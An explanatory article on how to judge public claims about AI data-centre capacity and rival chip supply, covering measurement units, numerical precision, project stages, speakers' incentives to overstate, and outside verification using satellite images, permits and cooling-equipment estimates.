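# Reliability of public claims about AI computing capacity and rivals' chip supply

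## What does a claim about AI computing capacity measure?

AI computing capacity is the amount of calculation that a company or country can devote to training and running AI models. It depends on specialised processors (AI chips, or accelerators), the data centres that house them and the electricity that powers them. Companies and governments regularly make public claims about how much capacity they have, how much they will build and how many chips a rival can make. Lenders, lawmakers and competitors act on these claims. Some claims have turned out wrong by a factor of two to four, and others were correct in a sense that few listeners had in mind. Judging a claim requires knowing which quantity the number measures and how far along the project is, and speakers often leave out both.

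In Abilene, Texas, for example, the software and cloud computing company Oracle runs a campus for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The campus is part of Stargate, a $500 billion building programme of OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. On 22 April 2026 Oracle posted that "200MW is already operational" at the site. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates data centre capacity from public evidence, had until then put the figure at 0.6 gigawatts (GW), or 600 megawatts (MW). The next day it lowered the figure to about 0.3 GW in *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), its overview of the American sites.

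The drop from 0.6 to 0.3 GW occurred because four buildings looked finished from above, but Oracle's post implied that only two were running. Oracle's figure was 0.2 GW rather than 0.3 because Epoch AI took Oracle to mean IT power, the electricity that the computing equipment can draw, and converted it to facility power, which adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI's page tracking the site, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, lists 103 MW of IT power per building, so two have 206 MW, close to Oracle's 200 MW, which supports that reading. If Oracle had meant facility power, its 200 MW would have left only about 143 MW for computing, enough for roughly 70,000 chips instead of 100,000.

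### Power, chips, H100-equivalents and dollars

Speakers state capacity in four currencies, and each can mislead in its own way.

Power figures are hard to interpret because the ratio of facility power to IT power, called power usage effectiveness (PUE), varies. Operators usually quote an annual average, which for Google was 1.09 in 2025. The size of an electricity connection depends on the peak ratio, which is higher because hot days require more cooling. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database uses a default peak of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. Developers may hope for a lower ratio. In *Powering progress*, Chan (2025) gave a design target of 1.2 to 1.3 on behalf of Crusoe, which built the Abilene campus.

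Facility power can be about 1.4 times IT power, which is enough to distort a comparison between sites. Crusoe reports 1.2 GW of facility power for Abilene, while the developer of another Stargate site, in neighbouring Shackelford County, reports 1.4 GW of IT power. Shackelford looks a sixth larger from these figures, but it has about 2 GW of facility power, which makes it about two-thirds larger.

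Chip counts sound more precise than power figures but are often less reliable. In March 2025, Crusoe (2025) announced that each Abilene building could run up to "50,000 NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s". An NVL72 is a rack of 72 chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Taken literally, that is 3.6 million chips per building, which would draw more than 7 GW, six times the entire campus's 1.2 GW. Counting 50,000 GB200 modules, which have two Blackwell chips each, gives 100,000 chips per building, but eight such buildings would need about 1.6 GW for the computing equipment alone. Of the three readings, only 50,000 single chips per building fits within 1.2 GW. In Epoch AI's experience, people in the industry usually mean single chips when they give counts like this.

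The type of chip matters as much as the unit being counted. In July 2024, Crusoe cited a figure of up to 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of AI chip that Nvidia sells, per building. A building with a fixed power supply holds fewer chips if each one draws more power, so a lower count does not necessarily mean a smaller building.

To compare sites with different chips, analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the Nvidia chip that dominated AI in 2023 and 2024. One H100e is the computing speed of one H100, measured by peak rate on 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI can therefore rank Google's sites, which run largely on Google's own TPU chips, alongside sites that Nvidia supplies. For an unfinished site, though, an H100e figure includes a guess about chips that its owner has yet to install. In April 2026 Epoch AI projected 4.2 million H100e for Shackelford;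 by July, its *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projected 3.6 million for the same 1.4 GW of IT power.

Dollars are the least precise of the four measures. Epoch AI estimates that each gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, with $26 billion going to servers and networking and $12 billion to buildings, land and utility works. A gigawatt of facility power typically costs $30 billion. At that rate, the slightly more than 9 GW that Stargate plans in the United States would cost about $270 billion, little more than half of the $500 billion headline figure. That figure may still be accurate, since a programme's total can include later generations of chips, power plants or running costs, but readers can't work out capacity from it.

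### Abilene's full design, converted

The complete Abilene design has eight buildings with 50,000 Blackwell chips each, or 400,000 chips. Epoch AI's formula for the electricity they need is:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

Server power per chip covers the chip itself and its share of the ordinary processors, memory and networking in the rack. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers the rest of the computing equipment. Eight buildings at 103 MW make 824 MW, and the formula run backwards gives about 1.8 kilowatts of server power for each chip. The other conversions follow:

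Facility power = IT power × peak PUE = 824 MW × 1.4 ≈ 1,150 MW, or about 1.2 GW

H100e = number of chips × speed per chip ÷ speed of an H100 = 400,000 × 5.0 ÷ 1.979 ≈ 1.0 million

Cost = 0.824 GW × $38 billion ≈ $31 billion

The speeds are in petaFLOPS, or thousand trillion operations per second, on 8-bit numbers. A Blackwell chip thus counts as about 2.5 H100e.

Analysts often know a site's power and have to infer its chips. They then reverse the formula, dividing the IT power by the power of one chip and by an overhead factor. Epoch AI uses a combined overhead of 1.74 when it has no better data. It guesses the type of chip from the owner's known purchases, assuming that chips go into service about three months after they are sold. If the guess is wrong, the estimate can be far off. If an analyst assumed that Abilene's 824 MW powered H100s, which draw up to 700 watts each, the same overhead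 would give about 680,000 chips. That is 70% more chips and a third less computing capacity than the campus was designed for.

### Precision

Computers store numbers at different lengths. A 64-bit number carries about sixteen significant digits, while a 4-bit number can take only sixteen different values. Short numbers need less circuitry and memory traffic, so a chip can process far more of them each second. Scientific simulation mostly needs long numbers, but AI models can work with short ones. As far as Epoch AI knows, most leading training runs use 8 bits, and inference (running a finished model) is more likely to use 4.

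One chip therefore has several speeds. The figures below, in teraFLOPS (trillions of operations per second), come from NVIDIA's specifications for the H100 and the GB200 rack, with the rack's figures divided by its 72 GPUs. DataCrunch's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 for AI Training and Inference* gives the 4-bit figure for the H100, which runs no faster on numbers shorter than 8 bits.

| Number format | H100 | Blackwell chip in a GB200 rack | Blackwell as a multiple of H100 |
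|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 1,979 | 10,000 | 5.1 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 5,000 | 2.5 |
| 16-bit | 989 | 2,500 | 2.5 |
| 32-bit | 67 | 80 | 1.2 |
| 64-bit | 67 | 40 | 0.6 |

So a Blackwell chip is five times as fast as an H100 or about half as fast, depending on the number format. The table also leaves out the inflated speeds that Nvidia normally quotes "with sparsity", which assume that the chip can skip calculations in which a number is zero. That assumption doubles the figure, but most real work does not benefit from it.

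Nvidia calls the GB200 rack an exascale computer, one that performs a billion billion operations per second. The rack reaches 1.44 exaFLOPS at 4 bits with sparsity, but 0.36 at 8 bits without sparsity and less than 0.003 at 64 bits. Nvidia lists 100 teraFLOPS at 64 bits for its successor, the GB300 rack, down from 2,880 for the GB200. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, explains that Nvidia replaced many of the 64-bit circuits with 4-bit and 6-bit ones, which AI customers want more.

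The largest gap of this kind in Oracle's statements concerns the type of cluster it is building at Abilene. In October 2025, Oracle (2025) advertised "16 zettaFLOPS of peak performance" from up to 800,000 Nvidia GPUs, without stating the numerical precision. (A zettaFLOPS is a thousand exaFLOPS.) That is 20 petaFLOPS per chip, which matches Nvidia's 4-bit figure with sparsity. Nothing Oracle wrote was false, but a reader who assumed the usual 8-bit measure would calculate 8 million H100e, when the chips amount to about 2 million. The same caution applies to government figures, such as China's national total, which its government publishes in exaFLOPS.

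### What peak speed leaves out

Even at a stated precision, peak speed is the rate at which a chip could calculate if data always arrived in time. Whether it does depends on memory and networking. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 and so counts as exactly one H100e, but it has 141 gigabytes of memory against 80 and reads from it over 40% faster. For inference with a large model, memory can matter more than calculation speed. Networking matters because a large training run spreads one calculation over thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results. The links between Blackwell chips are twice as fast as those between H100s, but H100e does not reflect this difference.

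Software and scheduling further reduce the computing capacity a company can use. Researchers measure the loss with model FLOPs utilization, the fraction of peak arithmetic capacity that goes into the model's own calculations. The Information reported, citing a person who had seen an internal memo, that Elon Musk's company xAI was getting about 11% from some 500,000 Nvidia GPUs. A researcher at a rival firm called that appallingly low, but said most of xAI's competitors struggled to exceed 40%. At 40%, about 140,000 of those GPUs would have done the same work. The ratio is rough because it relies on one leaked figure and one anonymous opinion, but it is large enough to outweigh most disagreements over how many chips a company owns.

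"Utilization" has another meaning in company reports. Oracle gave its GPU utilization as 97.9% on its September 2026 earnings call, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. This is most likely the share of chips that customers are renting or keeping busy, because it is too high to be the fraction of peak arithmetic. Investors can use that share to judge revenue, but rivals can learn very little from it about how much computing was done.

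### Dies, memory and packaging

Claims about how many chips a company or country can make also have a units problem, because one chip can contain several dies. A factory prints circuits on a round wafer of silicon and cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. Each printing step can cover only a limited area. A die that fills this area is "reticle-sized", according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's new six trillion transistor Vera Rubin superchip for AI*, and Nvidia's recent dies are that big. To build larger chips, Nvidia places several dies side by side in one package, next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The B300, the later Blackwell chip, has two dies and eight HBM stacks, according to SemiAnalysis. TrendForce (2025) reported that its successor, Rubin, also has two dies and connections for eight stacks, and that a Rubin Ultra version has four dies.

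Each B300 chip contains two dies, so a million working dies make 500,000 chips if the maker can also get four million HBM stacks and enough packaging capacity to join them. The scarcest of the three limits the output. Counting dies as chips doubles the total. In October 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs so far and that he expected sales of 20 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs by the end of 2026, according to CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025). He was counting dies, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-sales data converts the six million to three million chips. If Huang counted the forecast in the same way, the 20 million GPUs are ten million chips.

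### From announcement to use

The companies behind a data centre announce it, obtain permits, raise money, build it, connect power, install chips and start using them, though not always in that order. A capacity figure may be right for one of these stages and far too high for the next.

Announcements require the least commitment. In a March 2025 statement, Crusoe claimed 1.6 GW "under operations and construction" and a further pipeline of more than 10 GW "in development". Together these come to nearly 12 GW, of which over 85% had not reached construction. Permits are better evidence because an application for backup generators has to list the generators, but a permit does not oblige a company to build. Financing commits someone's money, though perhaps only for part of the project. The law firm Husch Blackwell advised Crusoe on a $15 billion joint venture for Abilene, while Epoch AI's estimate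 for the whole campus is $31.2 billion. The two figures are compatible because Epoch AI's estimate includes the chips, which Oracle owns.

The late stages are easier to confuse, partly because companies use "deliver" for two of them. The developer at Shackelford plans to deliver its first building in late 2026, meaning it will hand the tenant an empty building. Epoch AI notes that full operation comes only after that. On its September 2026 call, Oracle described six of Abilene's eight buildings, with 618 MW, as "delivered." Epoch AI takes this to mean that the chips are in place and ready to use, because Oracle supplies the chips, not the building.

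The word "running" has the same weakness. In September 2025, Oracle (2025) described the Abilene campus as "already up and running" in a fact sheet posted on the website of Jodey Arrington, a Texas congressman. OpenAI could use computers there, but by Epoch AI's count only one of the eight buildings was operating, with 103 of the planned 824 MW.

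## Why would a speaker overstate or understate capacity?

Companies that announce capacity early, as Oracle did at Abilene, have something to gain from it. McConnell and Muscarella (1985), in *Corporate Capital Expenditure Decisions and the Market Value of the Firm*, studied the share prices of 658 companies around announcements of future capital spending. Industrial companies' shares beat the market when they announced an increase and lagged it when they announced a cut. Chen, Ho and Shih, in *Intra-Industry Effects of Corporate Capital Investment Announcements*, found that rivals' shares fall on average when a firm announces an investment, and fall further when that firm is the first in its industry to do so.

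So a firm with little or no capacity has a reason to claim more than it has, and its listeners know this. Since the 1970s, economists and political scientists have worked out when listeners can still learn something from such a speaker.

### When talk is free

Cheap talk is a statement that takes the speaker no effort to make and brings no penalty if it proves false. The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In the model, a sender knows a quantity that a receiver does not, and the receiver takes an action that affects both of them. The sender would like the receiver to believe a figure somewhat different from the true one. Crawford and Sobel showed that the sender then reports, in effect, only a range in which the quantity lies.

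Suppose a site's capacity could be anything from 0 to 1,000 MW, with each figure equally likely. The owner knows the figure and a lender doesn't. The lender wants an accurate estimate, but the owner wants that estimate to be 100 MW too high. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the lender's estimate and the one that side wants. If the lender took exact figures at face value, the owner would add 100 MW to the true one, so the lender can't rely on them. Two vaguer messages remain credible. "Below 300 MW" leads the lender to estimate 150 MW, the midpoint of that range, and "above 300 MW" leads it to estimate 650 MW. An owner with exactly 300 MW wants the lender to estimate 400 MW, and both estimates miss that by 250 MW, so this owner has no preference between the messages. Owners with less capacity prefer the low message and owners with more prefer the high one, so the lender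 can trust both.

As many as five ranges are possible if the owner wants to add only 20 MW, but messages carry no information if the owner wants to add 250 MW or more. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender and receiver with identical interests can share everything, but when their interests are directly opposed, any message amounts to what theorists call babbling, which listeners rightly ignore.

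A vague phrase such as "gigawatt-scale campus" may therefore convey about as much as listeners can safely believe from a speaker with a stake in the matter. A more exact number from the same speaker may add nothing, so vagueness is not necessarily careless.

### When a false claim costs something

Most announcements cost the speaker at least a little, and an example shows how much that matters. Suppose one firm in three has capacity, and a firm gains 10 if lenders believe it has capacity. If announcing is free, a firm without capacity has the same reason to announce as a firm with it. Both announce, so lenders who hear an announcement still put the odds at one in three.

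Now suppose that a firm loses 12, through penalties, lawsuits or lost customers, if it announces capacity and fails to deliver. A bluffer gets 10 − 12 = −2 from announcing and 0 from silence, so it stays silent. A firm with capacity still gains 10 from announcing, and lenders can believe the announcements.

The penalty deters bluffing only if lenders are likely enough to discover the failure. If they discover only half of all failures, the expected cost of a bluff is 6 and bluffing is profitable again. With these numbers, the chance of discovery must exceed 10/12, or about 83%.

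The penalty also does less to screen out firms that don't know whether they will succeed, which describes most developers of large sites. A firm with a probability q of finishing expects

10 − 12 × (1 − q)

from announcing, and this is positive whenever q is above one in six. A project with a one-in-five chance is worth announcing. To keep out every project with less than even odds, the penalty would have to be 20, twice the gain. A penalty big enough to silence outright bluffers can therefore leave a public record full of long shots, most of which will fail without anyone having lied.

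Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed what kind of cost makes a signal informative. In his example, employers can't observe workers' productivity, which is 1 for some workers and 2 for others. Each unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group half as much. Employers pay 2 to workers whose education meets a threshold and 1 to everyone else. If the threshold is between 1 and 2 units, only the more productive workers find it worth reaching. Education separates the groups even if it teaches them nothing, because it costs the less productive workers more.

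A cost that falls equally on everyone doesn't separate real firms from bluffers. In the data-centre example, a flat fee of 4 leaves both the real firm and the bluffer with a gain of 6, and a flat fee of 11 drives both away. A deposit on transformers works better because the firm with a real site needs the transformers anyway, while the bluffer has to sell them at a loss. If the bluffer can resell them at close to the purchase price, as buyers sometimes can when equipment is scarce, the deposit is much weaker evidence that the site is real.

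Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) applied the idea to governments that threaten or promise, and distinguished two ways to make those statements credible. A leader can tie hands, by making a commitment so public that backing down would anger voters at home, or sink costs, by spending money at once, for instance on mobilising troops. In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal. Similarly, a data-centre developer can tie its hands by signing a contract with damages for late delivery, or sink costs by starting construction.

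However, physical construction does not settle whether a capacity claim is true. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) pointed out that military mobilisation costs money whatever happens and also raises the chance of winning a war. Once his model included both effects, bluffing became possible again. Construction similarly uses up money and makes finishing cheaper, but the owner can still stop. A half-built site is therefore good evidence about the odds of completion, but weaker evidence about the completion date.

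Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes the two cases that theorists usually study, one in which a speaker can lie without limit and one in which a speaker can withhold facts but not lie. Most public claims about computing capacity fall between them. A listed company's audited accounts are close to the second case, while an executive's remark about "development pipeline" is close to the first. The same company may issue both in one week.

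### Announced products

Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, studied products that become more valuable as more people use compatible ones. In such a market, announcing a new product early can decide which technology wins, because customers who would have bought the old product wait for the new one and the old product's user base stops growing. Even a true announcement can have this effect. AI chips fit the description fairly well, because customers write software for one maker's chips and find it expensive to switch.

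Vaporware is the software industry's name for products that arrive long after their announcement or never. In *Truth or Consequences*, Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) found that 47% of 123 key software products announced in advance between 1985 and 1995 were more than three months late. Only some delays are dishonest. In the model of *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware*, an incumbent may announce a product it doesn't intend to build in order to discourage a rival. It may also prefer silence, because an enthusiastic announcement would show the rival that the market is worth entering. Avoiding that signal is also a reason to understate capacity plans.

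Hendricks and Singhal (1997), in *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm*, found that companies lost 5.25% of their market value on average when they admitted missing an introduction date. Prasad Mishra and Bhabra (2001), in *Assessing the economic worth of new product pre-announcement signals*, found that share prices rose on product pre-announcements that contained evidence and were hard to reverse, but did not respond to those that a company could easily take back. This is roughly what Spence's condition predicts.

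### Announced plants

Announcements of new factories are a closer comparison for data centres than announcements of new software. Christensen and Caves (1997), in *Cheap Talk and Investment Rivalry in the Pulp and Paper Industry*, studied which announced capacity expansions companies later abandoned in eleven industries within the North American pulp and paper sector. Abandonment depended on how confident the company was at the start, how much it had already committed and what it learned afterwards, including rivals' plans. Unexpected announcements of rival projects made a company more likely to abandon its own in the less concentrated industries, but more likely to complete it in the more concentrated ones.

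A supplement that Christensen and Caves published separately reports effect sizes. The strongest predictor of abandonment by far is a variable labelled "No date", presumably for announcements without a completion date, which multiplies the odds of abandonment by about thirty. Each unexpected rival project raises the odds by about a quarter, or by about 60% if the count covers only projects in the same region. Companies with small market shares announced disproportionately many projects and abandoned more of them, partly because they more often planned to build on empty land. A company's record of finishing earlier projects had no statistically reliable effect, although Christensen and Caves tried six ways of measuring it. This may be because they had no record from before 1977. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that reputation alone will keep announcements honest.

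The difference between concentrated and unconcentrated industries matters to anyone who hopes to deter competitors by claiming a large capacity. *Lumpy Capacity Investment and Disinvestment Dynamics* (Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues, 2010) quotes Christensen and Caves, who described rivalry in the industry they studied as "some sort of race to add capacity". The average project there added 2.6% to an industry's capacity, so rivals were unlikely to miss one. The paper also describes how DuPont, which had 40% of the North American market for titanium dioxide, began a plant of twice the normal size in the early 1970s to pre-empt its rivals' expansion. This was a much more expensive way to deter them than a press release.

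American carmakers told a trade journal up to six months ahead how many cars they planned to build each month. Doyle and Snyder (1999), in *Information Sharing and Competition in the Motor Vehicle Industry*, compared these plans with actual production from 1965 to 1995. When a company announced a high figure, its rivals tended to raise their own plans and output. Rivals also produced more when a strike stopped one company's factories. This makes sense if they took a high plan as a sign of strong demand for cars in general, but saw a strike as affecting only the company involved. If the same holds for AI, announcing a huge campus may persuade competitors that demand is strong and lead them to build more.

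The carmakers' plans were also fairly accurate. By Doyle and Snyder's averages, plans made a month ahead exceeded production by 3.6% at General Motors, 1.5% at Ford and 1.0% at Chrysler, and strikes could account for most of the gap. This accuracy doesn't fit well with the model in *Preannouncing competitive decisions in oligopoly markets* (Corona and Nan, 2013), in which two competing firms both overstate their plans when demand is fairly certain. The most likely reason is that the carmakers' plans could be checked within weeks, every month, for thirty years. A data-centre developer may only ever announce one campus of a given size, and the claim may not be checkable for several years.

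Failed projects can also stay on the public record. Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev argue that managers who fear for their reputations delay abandoning a failed project until an industry-wide shock lets them quit when others do. A list of announced projects will then look healthiest just before many of them are abandoned at once.

### Which way each speaker leans

A developer raising money tends to overstate capacity, since lenders and tenants prefer a big project that seems certain. The $500 billion announced for Stargate is the best-known case. Within days of the announcement, Patel, Knuhtsen and colleagues (2025) wrote in *OpenAI Stargate Joint Venture Demystified* that only the first phase was certain, and that it was part of a committed $100 billion. Elon Musk said that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that construction had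 already started. Patel and colleagues thought each of them was partly right.

A landowner who wants a grid connection also tends to overstate capacity, but for a different reason. Land with a large connection sells for much more than land without one, so it makes sense to request more megawatts than any tenant has asked for, and to apply in several places at once. The overstatement usually appears on an application rather than in a speech. Connection fees, such as those in Texas, are an attempt to make large requests cost money.

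Chip makers' claims are often about a rival's capacity. In 2025, Nvidia argued to the Trump administration that it should be allowed to sell advanced chips to China. According to The Wire China, a news magazine that reviewed the report Nvidia submitted, the company warned that Huawei, its main Chinese rival, had "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand". A company that wants export limits lifted benefits if lawmakers think the limits have failed and its rival is strong. The incentive changes with the audience, because the same company would benefit if its investors thought the rival was weak.

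An official who defends the limits, by contrast, would like the rival's output to look small. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told Congress in June 2025 that China could make just 200,000 advanced chips that year, far below the estimates in Nvidia's report.

Officials seeking a budget have reason to overstate a rival's capacity and understate their own country's, since both strengthen the case for spending. Once the money is spent, they have reason to overstate their own country's capacity, because they have to show that the spending achieved something. A ministry's figures for national computing capacity may therefore be too high even when its speeches warn of falling behind.

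Chinese chip companies have to consider both state buyers and American regulators when they talk about capacity. State buyers want a supplier that can deliver in volume, which gives companies a reason to overstate. Huawei, for example, introduced a new chip in March 2026 and was preparing another for later that year, so it has customers to persuade. But American regulators may tighten controls on a company that appears to be succeeding, or ask how it obtained its dies, which gives companies a reason to understate their capacity or say nothing. Huawei and its manufacturing partner SMIC did not answer The Wire China's requests for comment. Their silence is equally consistent with having something to hide and with finding any number awkward for one audience or the other.

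Analysts who sell data have a weaker and less obvious bias. They gain from attention, which favours striking figures and early claims, and from a record of being right, which favours accuracy. The free part of the Stargate article by Patel and colleagues mentions that SemiAnalysis had covered the Abilene site publicly four months earlier, and in its paid data products for longer. The mention is advertising, but it works only if the earlier coverage was good.

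### Ways for a claim to mislead

Lying is only one possible explanation for a wrong capacity claim, and it is the hardest to establish. A lie requires that the speaker knew the claim was wrong, and outsiders rarely know what a company or ministry believed in private.

Premature claims are more common. Oracle's "up and running" claim was premature in September 2025. Such a claim may become true later, but until then it misleads anyone who needs to know current capacity, such as a customer choosing a supplier or an analyst comparing two companies' computing power this year.

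Some claims are correct but mislead through their units. Oracle's 16 zettaFLOPS and Jensen Huang's six million Blackwell GPUs were both correct in the units the speaker had in mind. Nvidia's report on Huawei had a related fault, counting Huawei's chips without mentioning that each does less work than an Nvidia chip, according to The Wire China. Gregory Allen, an expert on export controls, objected that having many chips "is not a synonym for being competitive in the marketplace".

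Capacity can also be overstated when people repeat conditional plans as facts. "Up to 800,000 GPUs" becomes 800,000 in a headline, and a programme with one certain phase becomes $500 billion of investment. The speaker may have stated every condition, and a reporter or politician may have dropped them. Nvidia's report also made a conditional forecast, that Huawei's production and sales "will soar" if Nvidia stays out of the Chinese market. The report gave no timeframe, so no later event could clearly prove the forecast wrong.

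Sincere error needs no motive at all. Epoch AI's earlier estimate for Abilene, about twice the corrected one, was a mistake of this kind.

Converting the units fixes an ambiguous figure, checking the original document usually restores a lost condition, and adding a date corrects a premature claim. Readers need to ask about the speaker's motive only when they suspect a falsehood.

### What a motive doesn't reveal

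A speaker with a stake in a claim may still be right. Altman had a strong interest in saying that Stargate was under construction, and it was. A listener who dismissed his claim because of that interest would have made a worse estimate than one who believed it.

The critics have interests too. Allen, who said that Nvidia was trying to "scare U.S. policymakers", supports export controls. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who told The Wire China that Huawei poses no global competitive threat to Nvidia at present, helped to design those controls as a government official. Since both sides have interests, a motive alone is not enough reason to discard a claim. McGuire's argument rests on how many chips each company makes and how fast each chip is, which other people can check.

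A reader who knows a speaker's motive can tell which way the speaker would like to push a figure, but not how far. In the earlier example of the lender and the owner, the lender knows that the owner's bias is exactly 100 MW upward and allows for it perfectly, but still estimates 350 MW too low when the site has 1,000 MW and almost 350 MW too high when it has just over 300 MW. A rule such as "halve whatever developers say" does worse. It penalises developers who report accurately and, once they learn of it, gives them a reason to double their figures.

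Knowing whether a speaker tends to overstate or understate is still useful, because it can turn a claim into a rough maximum or minimum. Oracle benefits if the Abilene site looks large, so its April 2026 figure for the site is unlikely to be far too low, and Epoch AI could reasonably cut its own higher estimate based on it. Likewise, a figure from a speaker who tends to understate can serve as a rough minimum.

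This works only if the speaker knows the truth. Oracle knows how many megawatts its chips draw at Abilene, but Nvidia doesn't know how many chips Huawei makes. Nvidia's report contained no new modelling and took its numbers from outside research groups, including the Center for Strategic and International Studies, SemiAnalysis and several Wall Street firms. Nvidia's interest may explain which estimates it chose and how it described them, but it can't show whether those estimates were too high.

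## How do analysts measure a data centre from outside?

A data centre turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, and a large one needs outdoor equipment to remove that heat. Outsiders can count this equipment to check a company's capacity claim independently. AI sites are especially easy to check because their chips are packed densely. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts a rack of 72 Blackwell chips at more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre.

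Epoch AI's researchers find a site, collect images, permits and company documents about it, and then use models to estimate its power, chip count and cost from this evidence.

### Finding the site

Analysts first look for a site's location in company announcements, news stories, social media posts and other people's databases, which may name only the county. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI searched satellite images of the county until it found a large area of freshly cleared land. It then compared the buildings there with those at an Amazon site it already knew in Indiana. Epoch AI also found Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus campus in the same Ohio business park.

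Companies make the search harder by filing paperwork under other names. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* cites Meta's use of a holding company called Wildcat LLC. Cleanview, which sells data on American power and data-centre projects, also found 312 pages on OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas under the name Longhorn Data Center. The air permit for Google's campus in Omaha, Nebraska, is in the name of Westwood Solutions LLC.

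### Satellite images

Cooling units, backup generators and a substation together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. The cooling units look like rectangular boxes with fans on top, and stand on the roof or around the building. The generators, usually diesel, stand in neat rows along the walls. The substation, which connects the site to the grid, looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables on it, though in China it is often inside its own building.

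*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a guide from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that a building the size of a data centre with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. Cryptocurrency mines are harder to rule out because they also use a great deal of power. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on verifying international AI agreements, cites a US government count of 137 such mines in the United States, the largest using up to 500 MW. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that ordinary satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. Analysts usually need a document or an announcement to establish that a site is for AI.

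Images are better at showing when things happened. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels ten metres across, small enough to show cleared land and new buildings. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires pixels of about 30 centimetres or less, and those images must be bought. FAS gives prices from roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, and says that a recent high-resolution image can cost several thousand dollars. Epoch AI's record of the Nebraska campus, *Google Omaha*, lists only five high-resolution images for a project that began in November 2021.

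Even cheap images can disprove a claim about construction. In April 2025 Khazna, a data-centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its 100 MW site in Ajman were complete. FAS compared the announcement with an image taken 18 days earlier, which showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was still incomplete in an image from August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but the announcement also delayed the project. Khazna had promised to start operating by the third quarter of 2025, and now expected to complete the first phase in December 2026.

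Satellite images don't show chips, server racks, indoor chillers or who rents the computers. Clouds can hide a site for weeks. A substation beside a data centre may serve a neighbour, and the power plant that supplies a site may be many miles away. FAS notes that pictures taken before the roof goes on can sometimes show how many rows of racks the builders have planned.

### Permits and company documents

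Diesel generators pollute the air, so data centres normally need air-quality permits for them. The permit applications, which many local governments post online, list the number and size of the generators and often the address, owner, blueprints and number of buildings planned. Operators often install enough backup power to run the whole site at its peak, so the generators' combined output gives a rough estimate of facility power. This estimate is becoming less reliable because, according to Epoch AI, some of the largest AI sites now have much less backup than they would need to run at full power.

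Permits are useful evidence, but a construction permit can cover more generators than a company has installed. In March 2023, Nebraska's environment department (NDEE) issued a construction permit that allowed 176 main backup generators at Google's Omaha site. The later operating permit covers only the generators Google has installed, and the department's summary of the draft, *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), lists 81. An analyst who treated the construction permit as a description of the site would have estimated its backup power at more than twice the installed level.

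The 81 installed generators provide a check on Epoch AI's figures. At full load they burn fuel at a rate of about 590 MW. Large diesel generators typically turn 35% to 40% of that energy into electricity, which gives 205 to 235 MW. Epoch AI lists 158 MW of IT power for the two buildings they serve, or about 190 MW of facility power at the ratio of facility to IT power it usually uses for Google. The generators could carry that load with a few to spare, as one would expect.

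Permits are also among the best evidence of future plans. The Nebraska department, now called DWEE, has proposed a permit for 76 more main generators and 24 more cooling towers at the site. The first two buildings have 14 towers in total, so Google evidently plans a large expansion.

A company can also build more than its permits allow. FAS reports that xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and an image from that October shows 12.

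Company documents fill some of the remaining gaps. Crusoe's 2024 impact report gave the power and number of chips planned for Abilene, and tax agreements, contractors' websites and grid operators' announcements can be just as specific. But an estimate that draws on a company's statements can't independently test them. For example, Epoch AI cut its Abilene figure because of Oracle's post, so the later match between their figures doesn't confirm Oracle's claim.

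### From fans to megawatts

404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, who says the group concentrates on cooling because it is a good clue to power use, which in turn leads to computing capacity and cost. To turn a picture of cooling units into megawatts, Epoch AI studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It found that a unit's capacity depends closely on its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it covers. Once the researchers have estimated the capacity of one unit, they calculate:

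IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead is needed because the units also remove heat from power supplies and lighting, not only from computers.

Omaha is the example that Epoch AI uses to show that the model works. A close-up shows one building with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the caption gives the model's estimate of total cooling capacity as 210.5 MW. The state's permit lists a maximum water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's rules of thumb, a flow of three gallons a minute corresponds to one cooling-tower ton, which is 4,396 watts of heat:

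144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

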